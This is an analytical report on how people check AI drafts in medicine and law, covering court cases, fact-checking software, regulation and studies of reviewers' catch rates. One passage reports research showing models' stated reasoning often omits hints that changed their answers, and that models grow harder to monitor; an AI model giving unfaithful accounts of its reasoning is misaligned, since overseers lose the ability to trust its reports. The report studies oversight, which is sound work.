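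To find omissions, a reviewer has to start with the evidence and then check the draft against it. A doctor can list the symptoms, allergies, drug changes and agreed follow-up from the transcript of a visit, then look for each in the note. A lawyer can run a new search for decisions of the court that will hear the case. This usually repeats only part of the original work. A doctor can also quickly test for the omissions most likely to hurt the patient by writing down the two or three decisions made during a visit before opening the draft, though this won't reveal a symptom that the doctor has also forgotten.

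### Arbuckle v. Tanner

In August 2026 the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal dismissed a self-represented father's appeal of an order on parenting time and child support. *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026) describes how the other side discovered that his court transcripts were false. The rules required him to file a transcript from a certified court reporter. Lynn Connors, a lawyer for his former partner, noticed that the first transcript was incomplete, and the court allowed him to file another.

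Connors ordered a transcript of her own and found 39 discrepancies between it and the new version. She contacted the transcriber named on both of the father's versions, who had neither prepared nor certified them. The father admitted using AI tools to assemble the appeal, but claimed that the AI had copied the certification from a genuine transcript on his computer without his knowledge. Justice Robin Gogan rejected this as an excuse. She wrote that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool", and found that he had known he was breaking the rules.

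Connors needed both checks. The independent transcript showed that the text was wrong, but certified transcribers can make mistakes too, so only the transcriber could say that the certification was false. Hopkins observes in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that nobody found the problem by looking harder at the same document. A signature or an official format usually lets readers skip some checking, but AI can now copy both.

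Gogan credited diligent counsel with preventing an appeal on an inaccurate record. LIANS, which insures lawyers in Nova Scotia, concludes from this that lawyers should check their opponents' documents as well as their own. The extra checking will make cases more expensive when one side uses AI carelessly, and the other side may have to pay for it.

### How software checks a draft

Software can do some of this checking by splitting the draft into single claims, retrieving evidence for each one, and assessing whether the evidence supports the claim.

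Suppose a note contains the sentence "Her kidney function has declined, and she will continue metformin at the current dose." The software splits it into a claim about the kidneys and a claim about the drug, because good evidence for the first might otherwise hide a lack of evidence for the second. It then searches the chart or transcript for passages about each claim. A language model compares each claim with what the search found and labels it supported, contradicted or lacking evidence.

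Each step can go wrong. The splitting step may drop a word such as "not" or "possibly". The search may return an old prescription instead of today's conversation and lead the model to label the wrong metformin dose as supported. The model may also mislabel a claim when the search has returned the right passage. A claim that lacks evidence may still be true, because the doctor may have examined the patient without speaking. A person therefore has to decide what to do with it.

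In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) automatically check AI-written clinical text against the patient's electronic health record. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies claim-by-claim checking to answers to medical questions. It explains that retrieval-augmented generation improves such answers but does not validate each claim or trace it to a source.

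SourceCheckup, another automated system, tests whether the sources cited in AI-written medical answers support the statements attached to them. Its developers found that a valid link did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the AI had retrieved documents before writing, according to *When fluency outpaces provenance*. The article distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. A trial in adults may be real and accurately quoted but still be a poor basis for a child's dose. The usual list of links shows only whether a source exists, and not always reliably.

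In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson inserted errors into legal briefs and tested how well AI systems found them. Williams reports that the most sensitive system found 83% of the errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. At those rates, a checker reviewing a brief with 100 citations, 12 of them false, would find about ten of the false ones, miss two, and wrongly flag more than ten correct ones.

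A lawyer could use such a checker to decide which citations to read first. Reading only those would be risky, because the systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names but not wrong page references or misstatements of what a case held. Misstated holdings are also the errors that take a lawyer the most time to find.

### When the checker shares the drafter's errors

An AI checker is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the draft. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is likely when AI evaluates AI without outside evidence. A model that has learned a false rule from its training data may repeat it in every answer, and the agreement among its answers then looks like confirmation. A second model trained on similar text may have learned the same rule. The article cites earlier studies in which models often failed to correct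 their own reasoning without outside feedback, but it does not measure how often current checkers in hospitals or law firms repeat a drafter's mistakes.

Giving the checker the text of the cited case removes part of the problem, because the checker no longer has to rely on its training. It may still misread the case in the same way as the drafter. The drafter and checker may also share a faulty source. If speech recognition turns "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty", the scribe will write fifty, and a checker that reads the transcript will confirm it. Only the audio, the prescription or someone who was in the room can reveal the mistake.

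Software that follows fixed rules does not share a language model's learned errors. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a legal system in which AI may draft probabilistically as long as verification is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Programs can already do the simplest checks this way, such as looking up a case number or searching a decision for an exact quotation. The paper also proposes expressing legal claims in a formal language, so that software could check an argument much as it checks a mathematical proof. Someone would still have to decide whether the formal version captured what the court meant, and whether a witness's account fitted the terms of the rule.

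### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI will bring a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value will often be negligible. Yuvaraj bases this argument on AI's lack of connection to reality, its lack of transparency, and lawyers' duties of honesty to the court. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), a summary for general readers, Yuvaraj calls the argument a hypothesis and adds that mistakes harm clients more as lawyers place more trust in AI.

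The best reply is that lawyers already had to verify their work. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, points out that lawyers routinely check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and argues that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. It also argues that, long before AI arrived, many litigators were citing cases they had not read. A reader replied in the comments that searching for a nonexistent case is a new kind of work, since a textbook or citator leads a lawyer to real cases.

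Neither side measured the time. Whether AI saves time after checking depends largely on how much reading the lawyer would have done anyway. A lawyer who researches a brief by hand reads the cases while deciding which to cite. When AI chooses the cases, the lawyer reads them while checking the draft instead.

Suppose a lawyer preparing a brief without AI spends five hours reading cases and five writing. AI cuts the writing to one hour, but correcting its mistakes takes another. If the lawyer still spends five hours reading, the total falls from ten hours to seven. If the AI draft cites twice as many cases, the reading takes ten hours and the total rises to twelve. A lawyer who skips the reading finishes in two hours but risks filing a brief like Howe's.

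*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that drafts reports on how well patients with chronic diseases are following their treatment and places charts of the patient's data beside the text. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports, most of them for higher-risk patients, and rated each on a ten-point scale where 5 meant the same as writing it by hand, which typically takes at least 15 minutes.

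The drafts averaged 4.86 for overall quality, close to the physicians' own standard. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and found one minor safety concern and no critical ones. Yet their average rating for time saved was 4.79, which was not significantly different from 5, and one physician rated the system clearly worse than writing by hand. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", in which physicians check the whole report however accurate the AI is, because they remain responsible for all of it.

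The study is too small to settle the question, and it recorded the physicians' impressions of time instead of timing them. It also didn't track what they read, so the researchers proposed complete rereading as an explanation but didn't observe it. Still, the result is evidence against a time saving large enough for these physicians to notice. It also gives less reason to expect that a convenient display alone will make checking quick, since this one put the evidence beside each section.

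Average time can also hide a change in who does the work. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but adds fifteen minutes of checking for an experienced colleague. A firm that counts only the drafting time will think it has saved time, and may then give the same colleague more drafts than anyone could check.

When checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth, people tend to stop. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that concern for patients keeps review going in medicine and court sanctions do so in law. That may be true of both professions in general, but Howe filed his briefs after sanctions had been in the news for more than two years. Academic publishing shows how far checking can decline. Cao cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to a major AI conference. At least 50 contained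 fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed, although looking up the references would have exposed them.

When verifying AI output takes a lot of work, Williams writes, a lawyer can decline the task, do it without AI, or check everything even if that means redoing the work. She can also check what she can and accept the remaining risk, though this may leave her liable. The most promising option is to divide the task and use AI only for the parts that are reliable and easy to check. A filing deadline may take an hour to work out from several overlapping rules but only minutes to confirm. A survey of every relevant case can take almost as long to check as to write, so starting with AI may save little time.

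## What explanations and source links give the reviewer

Many vendors attach an explanation to an AI output so that the reviewer has less to look up. "Explanation" can mean four things: links to the evidence used, a stated chain of reasoning, a measure of which inputs mattered, or documentation of how developers built and tested the system. Only the links lead the reviewer to independent evidence about the case at hand.

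### Four things called an explanation

Suppose software advises a doctor to halve a patient's metformin dose because her kidney function has declined. Each kind of explanation would give the doctor something different to check.

| Explanation | What the doctor might see | What the doctor can check | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source links | Last month's kidney result and a dosing guideline | Whether both exist and support the advice | Whether the software missed a newer result |
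| Stated reasoning | A sentence arguing that the result is below the guideline's threshold, so the dose should fall | Whether each step is true and follows from the one before | Whether the software reached its answer this way |
| Measure of inputs | A chart that ranks kidney function first and age second | Whether the advice depends on something irrelevant | Whether the kidney result is correct or the dose is right |
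| Documentation | A summary of the patients in the developer's tests and the error rate | Whether those patients resembled this one | Whether the software is wrong this time |

A link to the line that contains a kidney result saves more time than a link to the whole chart. Some products write the answer first and look for a source afterwards, so the answer may not be based on the linked page. A doctor can still use that page to check whether it supports the advice. The greater risk is that the software selects what the doctor reads. If it missed last week's result, the advice will be out of date even though every link works.

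A doctor can check a model's stated reasoning much like a colleague's argument, but that reasoning is not a reliable record of how the model got its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but newer ones may give reviewers even less to read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

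Software can measure how much each input affects a prediction by changing that input. If a patient's predicted risk of sepsis falls from 70% to 40% when the program replaces her kidney result with an average one, that result accounts for 30 percentage points of the prediction. For an X-ray, the program can produce a heat map, which colours the areas that affect the prediction most. The map may reveal that a model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the image instead of the lungs.

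These measures can also mislead. When two inputs carry the same information, changing either one alone may barely affect the output, so both seem unimportant. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced models' learned settings with random ones, and some methods still produced much the same heat maps.

Documentation helps whoever decides which product to buy and how much review its output needs, because it supplies an estimate of *p*, the probability of a harmful error in the earlier calculation. But a doctor who knows that the software was wrong for 2% of test patients still doesn't know whether it is wrong for the current patient.

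### Experiments on heat maps and source links

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heat maps in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Without AI, the clinicians were correct 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with a heat map raised it by 4.4 points.

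The researchers also used deliberately biased models, including one that favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80 years old. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps should have revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the image, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with them, which was not a statistically significant improvement. About two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased in this way, so many may not have known what a suspicious heat map would look like. They were also judging written cases, and might have been more careful with real patients.

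Source links have helped more than explanations, at least when people open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with the help of a language model. Written explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the model provided sources, they relied less on its wrong answers.

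*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, is less encouraging. They showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. An unopened link can therefore make an answer more persuasive without making it safer. Neither experiment tested doctors or lawyers at work, and professionals may check more often because they are responsible for the result.

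### Is validation better than explanation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual prediction. A heat map may mark part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to a sign of infection or to a flaw in the image. Doctors tend to assume that the model responded to what they would have looked for. The researchers prefer thorough validation, which means testing how well the system performs on many patients, including patients from places other than where developers trained it. Doctors already prescribe some drugs based on trial results without fully understanding how the drugs work.

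This is a good argument about how a hospital should choose software, and the results Jabbour and colleagues published two years later support it. But validation does little for a person who wants to challenge a decision. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to advocate for themselves.

If an insurer refuses to pay for a scan and tells the patient only that its software is right 98% of the time, she can't do anything with that figure. If it tells her that it refused because her file contains no record of physiotherapy, she can send the record. A litigant similarly needs to know which evidence to challenge. Both need the facts and rules behind the decision and access to someone with the power to change it, but they don't need an account of the model's inner workings. Ghassemi and colleagues were objecting to the use of explanations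 as proof that a prediction is sound, so an insurer could accept their argument and still owe the patient reasons for its decision.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. For example, a route drawn through a maze is easy to verify because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall, even if finding the route would have taken much longer. A list of the inputs that most affected a prediction usually doesn't help a reviewer verify the prediction, because they have nothing to compare the list with.

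Their view fits the experimental results better than a general verdict for or against explanations. It also suggests that a clinic could test a product before buying it by giving reviewers drafts that contain known errors, with and without the explanation, and measuring how many errors they find and how long they take. For the metformin note, the most useful explanation would probably be a link to the moment in the recording when the doctor changed the dose.

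### The FDA's review-of-basis test

American law treats a clinician's ability to check some software as a reason not to regulate it as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device, and so needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four criteria:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing;
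- it works from medical information, such as test results and guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's judgment without replacing it;
- it enables that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how to meet the last criterion. It recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. In one of the agency's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient's details match the criteria in practice guidelines, and indicates whether expected information was missing from the record, so a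 doctor could verify the advice. Much of the other material FDA recommends documents the program's general reliability.

Under the guidance, FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The reviewer then sees no alternatives and has to think of them without the software's help.

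Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its basis and automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events may be exempt from the device rules, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours is not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A family doctor with fifty results to sign before lunch may have no more time per decision than a colleague in the emergency department, but FDA could treat the family doctor's software as non-urgent.

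The criterion concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, so a program can meet it even if no clinician opens the explanation. In that case nobody has checked the advice, since FDA left the checking to the clinician. The agency is also considering how to regulate generative AI in patient care. Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* that in August the agency published a discussion paper on the technology's "unique risks".

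### The end of federal model cards

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes or a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these facts include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it.

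ONC will drop the model card requirement on December 28, 2026, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. The change is part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, which the agency published in October as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026). ONC had first proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported that it would remove 14 instead, but would still drop the model card requirement.

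ONC's reasons for the change were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of public comments on the subject opposed the change. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. Other commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers are the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety.

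Those commenters have the better argument. A committee choosing between two sepsis alerts needs a description of the training data, but a doctor deciding whether to act on a single alert has little use for it, so it isn't surprising that few doctors read the cards.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their contracts, which will be easier for a large hospital system than for a small clinic. FDA's guidance still gives some developers a reason to disclose similar facts, because this helps keep their software outside the device rules. However, no agency routinely checks what they disclose.

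Hospitals will also need records of how their tools perform in use, because a model card written before deployment can't include those results. In the Texas part of a Medicare pilot on approving treatments in advance, for example, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share approved rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest.

### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's AI Act entitles organisations that use AI and people affected by it to different information. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for organisations to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known limitations, foreseeable risks, human oversight and how to collect the logs the Act requires. These instructions resemble the American model card, but they must also include, where applicable, information that helps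 the organisation explain an output.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision affects them significantly and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if it rests on a system listed in the Act's third annex. The list includes software that sets health insurance prices, decides who qualifies for public healthcare or triages emergency patients. It doesn't include diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient whose doctor relied on such software for a wrong diagnosis can't use Article 86.

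The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably have little practical use before those dates.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, legislation authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under Article 15, people subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

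The EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. A complex formula would not be enough. A company might instead tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which will weigh the competing interests.

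A patient who is refused a scan needs an explanation that tells her which fact to correct. But Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based *solely* on automation, so an insurer may be able to avoid it by having a person make the decision, though a token approval may not be enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

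### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American federal courts are considering what a party must show before AI output can serve as evidence. Under Rule 702, expert testimony must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid those requirements by offering AI output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. The law firm Proskauer gives the example of a malpractice case in which an AI report concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis.

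The proposed Rule 707 would hold AI output presented without an expert to the standards of Rule 702. The evidence rules committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment. The Justice Department dissented, believing that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the need for a new rule was speculative. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar disagreed, and told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

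Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice warned that it could make long-accepted evidence, such as location data and surveillance footage, harder to admit. Others feared that poorer litigants could not afford the experts needed to analyse complex systems. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the rule would encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. The rule would also not address deepfakes, where the dispute is over whether AI made the evidence.

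In response, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and to require advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but the court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

Under the committee's draft note, courts should usually find that a party has not shown a system to be reliable if nobody can explain it. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing evidence, such as validation studies, that it rarely errs. This gives validation much of the weight that Ghassemi and colleagues wanted but leaves the burden on the party offering the evidence, where it belongs because the opponent can't cross-examine software. Judges would consider, among other things, whether the opponent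 had received enough information about how and why the process works.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek comments on the new draft yet, and planned to have technology experts examine it in the autumn. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, left the rule for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect. Until then, Rule 702 governs AI output when a testifying expert relies on it. When no expert testifies, judges decide for themselves how much proof of reliability to demand.

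## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

The earlier calculation of when a review is worthwhile assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors. Several researchers have measured the catch rate by planting errors in some AI outputs, mixing these with correct outputs, and counting how many errors professionals caught. Most found rates well below 60%.

### Replies to patients

Many health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 drafts in a simulated inbox. Four drafts contained errors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic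 ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the errors in four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

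Four errors are too few for a precise estimate, and no patient was at risk. The study also had no group of physicians writing replies unaided, so it can't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis without a draft.

Chen and colleagues (2024) estimated how much harm such drafts could do if nobody edited them. Six radiation oncologists judged GPT-4's answers to 100 invented questions from cancer patients. They considered 58.3% of the answers fit to send without editing, according to *Mass General Brigham* in Becker's Hospital Review. They thought 7.1% would put the patient's safety at risk if left unedited, and 0.6% carried a risk of death.

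If reviewers missed two-thirds of that 7.1%, nearly 5% of the messages sent would still be unsafe. The figure is probably lower today, because GPT-4 is an old model. Doctors may not catch the most dangerous errors any more often than other errors, since 15 of Biro's 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis.

### Scans and heart tracings

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

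| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how they work with a real product. The experiment also compared good suggestions with bad ones rather than with unaided reading, so part of the fall is the loss of the help a correct suggestion would have given.

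*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. On the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers gave a normal rating in 63.3% of readings without AI, but only 23.3% with it. Among moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the last result is weak evidence that AI errors don't sway experts, especially as Dratsch's experts accepted or made a wrong rating more than half the time.

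Reviewers did better in an older study of real practice. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity also print a suggested diagnosis. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians caught about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, perhaps because the tracing was on the same page as the diagnosis. Even so, 10% of the wrong diagnoses led to unnecessary drugs.

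### Diagnostic advice from chatbots

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial held in Pakistan in 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half the physicians could see the original recommendations, while the other half could see a set with errors planted in three of the six.

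Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1%. If these averages cover all six cases and the sound recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the losses on the three cases with flawed advice were about twice as large as these average differences. The training did not prevent these losses, and the trial had no untrained group to show whether it reduced them.

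Both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulation, with 223 health professionals, which suggests that bad advice is worse. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy below the professionals' baseline.

A trial in real consultations found less sign of deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a test of whether specialists were copying the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who did not, and the two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the test would probably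 not reveal a physician who followed the chatbot on the few occasions when it was wrong.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are out of date. This matters more for Chen's estimate of harm than for the catch rates, because Dratsch and Qazi chose the errors used in their studies. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

### The missing evidence on lawyers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on practising lawyers. Williams notes that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how severe the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to catch them. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025) is perhaps the nearest. Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do legal tasks with and without AI, then looked for invented material in the finished work. Calculating a catch rate would also require knowing how many errors the students removed.

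Sanctions cases have the same limitation, since courts don't see the fake citations that lawyers delete before filing. A lawyer's catch rate also depends heavily on the type of error. Looking up a citation exposes an invented case but not a misstated holding. Courts and firms would therefore be guessing if they assumed a single catch rate for "lawyer review" or borrowed one from medicine.

### Why reviewers miss errors

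Seeing an answer first pulls people's judgment towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A physician who reads a worried parent's message beside a draft reply about stomach bugs starts from that explanation instead of the child's symptoms, and needs a reason to abandon it. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in their study, where the replies that oncologists edited from GPT-4 drafts resembled those drafts more than the replies they wrote without AI did.

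Fluent writing may also make errors easier to miss. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Results from older speech-recognition software, which often produced obvious nonsense, are consistent with this idea. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with that software from 63.6% to 7.8%.

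Checking also takes time that reviewers may not have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. In Craven (2026), *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, Chevon Rariy, a physician on an FDA advisory committee, says that asking already burnt-out clinicians to audit every AI output is neither realistic nor sustainable.

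One reason reviewers miss errors is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same pattern among radiologists by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer is rare in that work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, they missed only 12%.

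People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a problem. The size of this effect may differ between searching an image and proofreading a clinical note, but Biro and colleagues suspected that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Errors appeared in 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of Dratsch's later suggestions and half of Qazi's flawed set, which is much more often than they would in a good product. Reviewers could therefore catch an even smaller share of errors in daily use, unless responsibility for real patients makes doctors more careful.

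### How a better AI can lower the catch rate

A hospital may lose part of the benefit of a more accurate AI because its doctors catch a smaller share of the remaining errors when errors are rarer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows mathematically that this can happen even with a perfectly rational reviewer.

Suppose that an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Finding it then saves 590 minutes. In the model, each further minute of checking finds about one-fifth of the errors still in the drafts. That minute is worth spending only while one-fifth of the remaining error rate, multiplied by 590, exceeds one. The reviewer should therefore stop when the remaining error rate falls to

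*p*₀ = 5 / 590 ≈ 0.85%

If the AI's error rate, *p*, is higher than *p*₀, the best checking time is 5 × ln(*p*/*p*₀) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the reviewer catches a fraction 1 − *p*₀/*p* of the errors. If *p* is lower than *p*₀, checking costs more than it saves.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Outputs with an error after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
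| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

In this model, reducing the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% saves the reviewer more than eleven minutes per draft, but patients get just as many errors as before. Patients benefit only if the AI becomes so good that checking is no longer worthwhile, or if checking becomes easier.

Real reviewers don't know the error rate, and one who trusts the AI too much does worse than the table suggests. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was told the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told a rate one-tenth as high, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment did not test people, but most of Biro's physicians trusted the drafts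 and missed the errors, which fits the same pattern.

A more accurate AI can leave patients worse off if doctors catch a smaller share of its errors. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the catch rate falls from 90% to 40%, the share of outputs with an uncaught error rises from 1% to 1.2%. A hospital that upgrades its AI scribe therefore needs to measure its doctors' catch rate again, because the rate measured with the old version may be far too high for the new one.

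### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, the second catches 60% of what the first missed, and 16% of the errors remain. If they miss the same errors, 40% remain, the same as with one reviewer. Most pairs fall somewhere between, even when they never discuss the draft, because some errors are hard for everybody to catch.

| Situation | Calculation | Errors that remain |
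|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' misses are unrelated | 0.4 × 0.4 | 16% |
| Half the errors are easy (each reviewer catches 90%) and half are hard (each catches 30%) | 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.7² | 25% |
| The reviewers miss the same errors | 0.4 × 1 | 40% |
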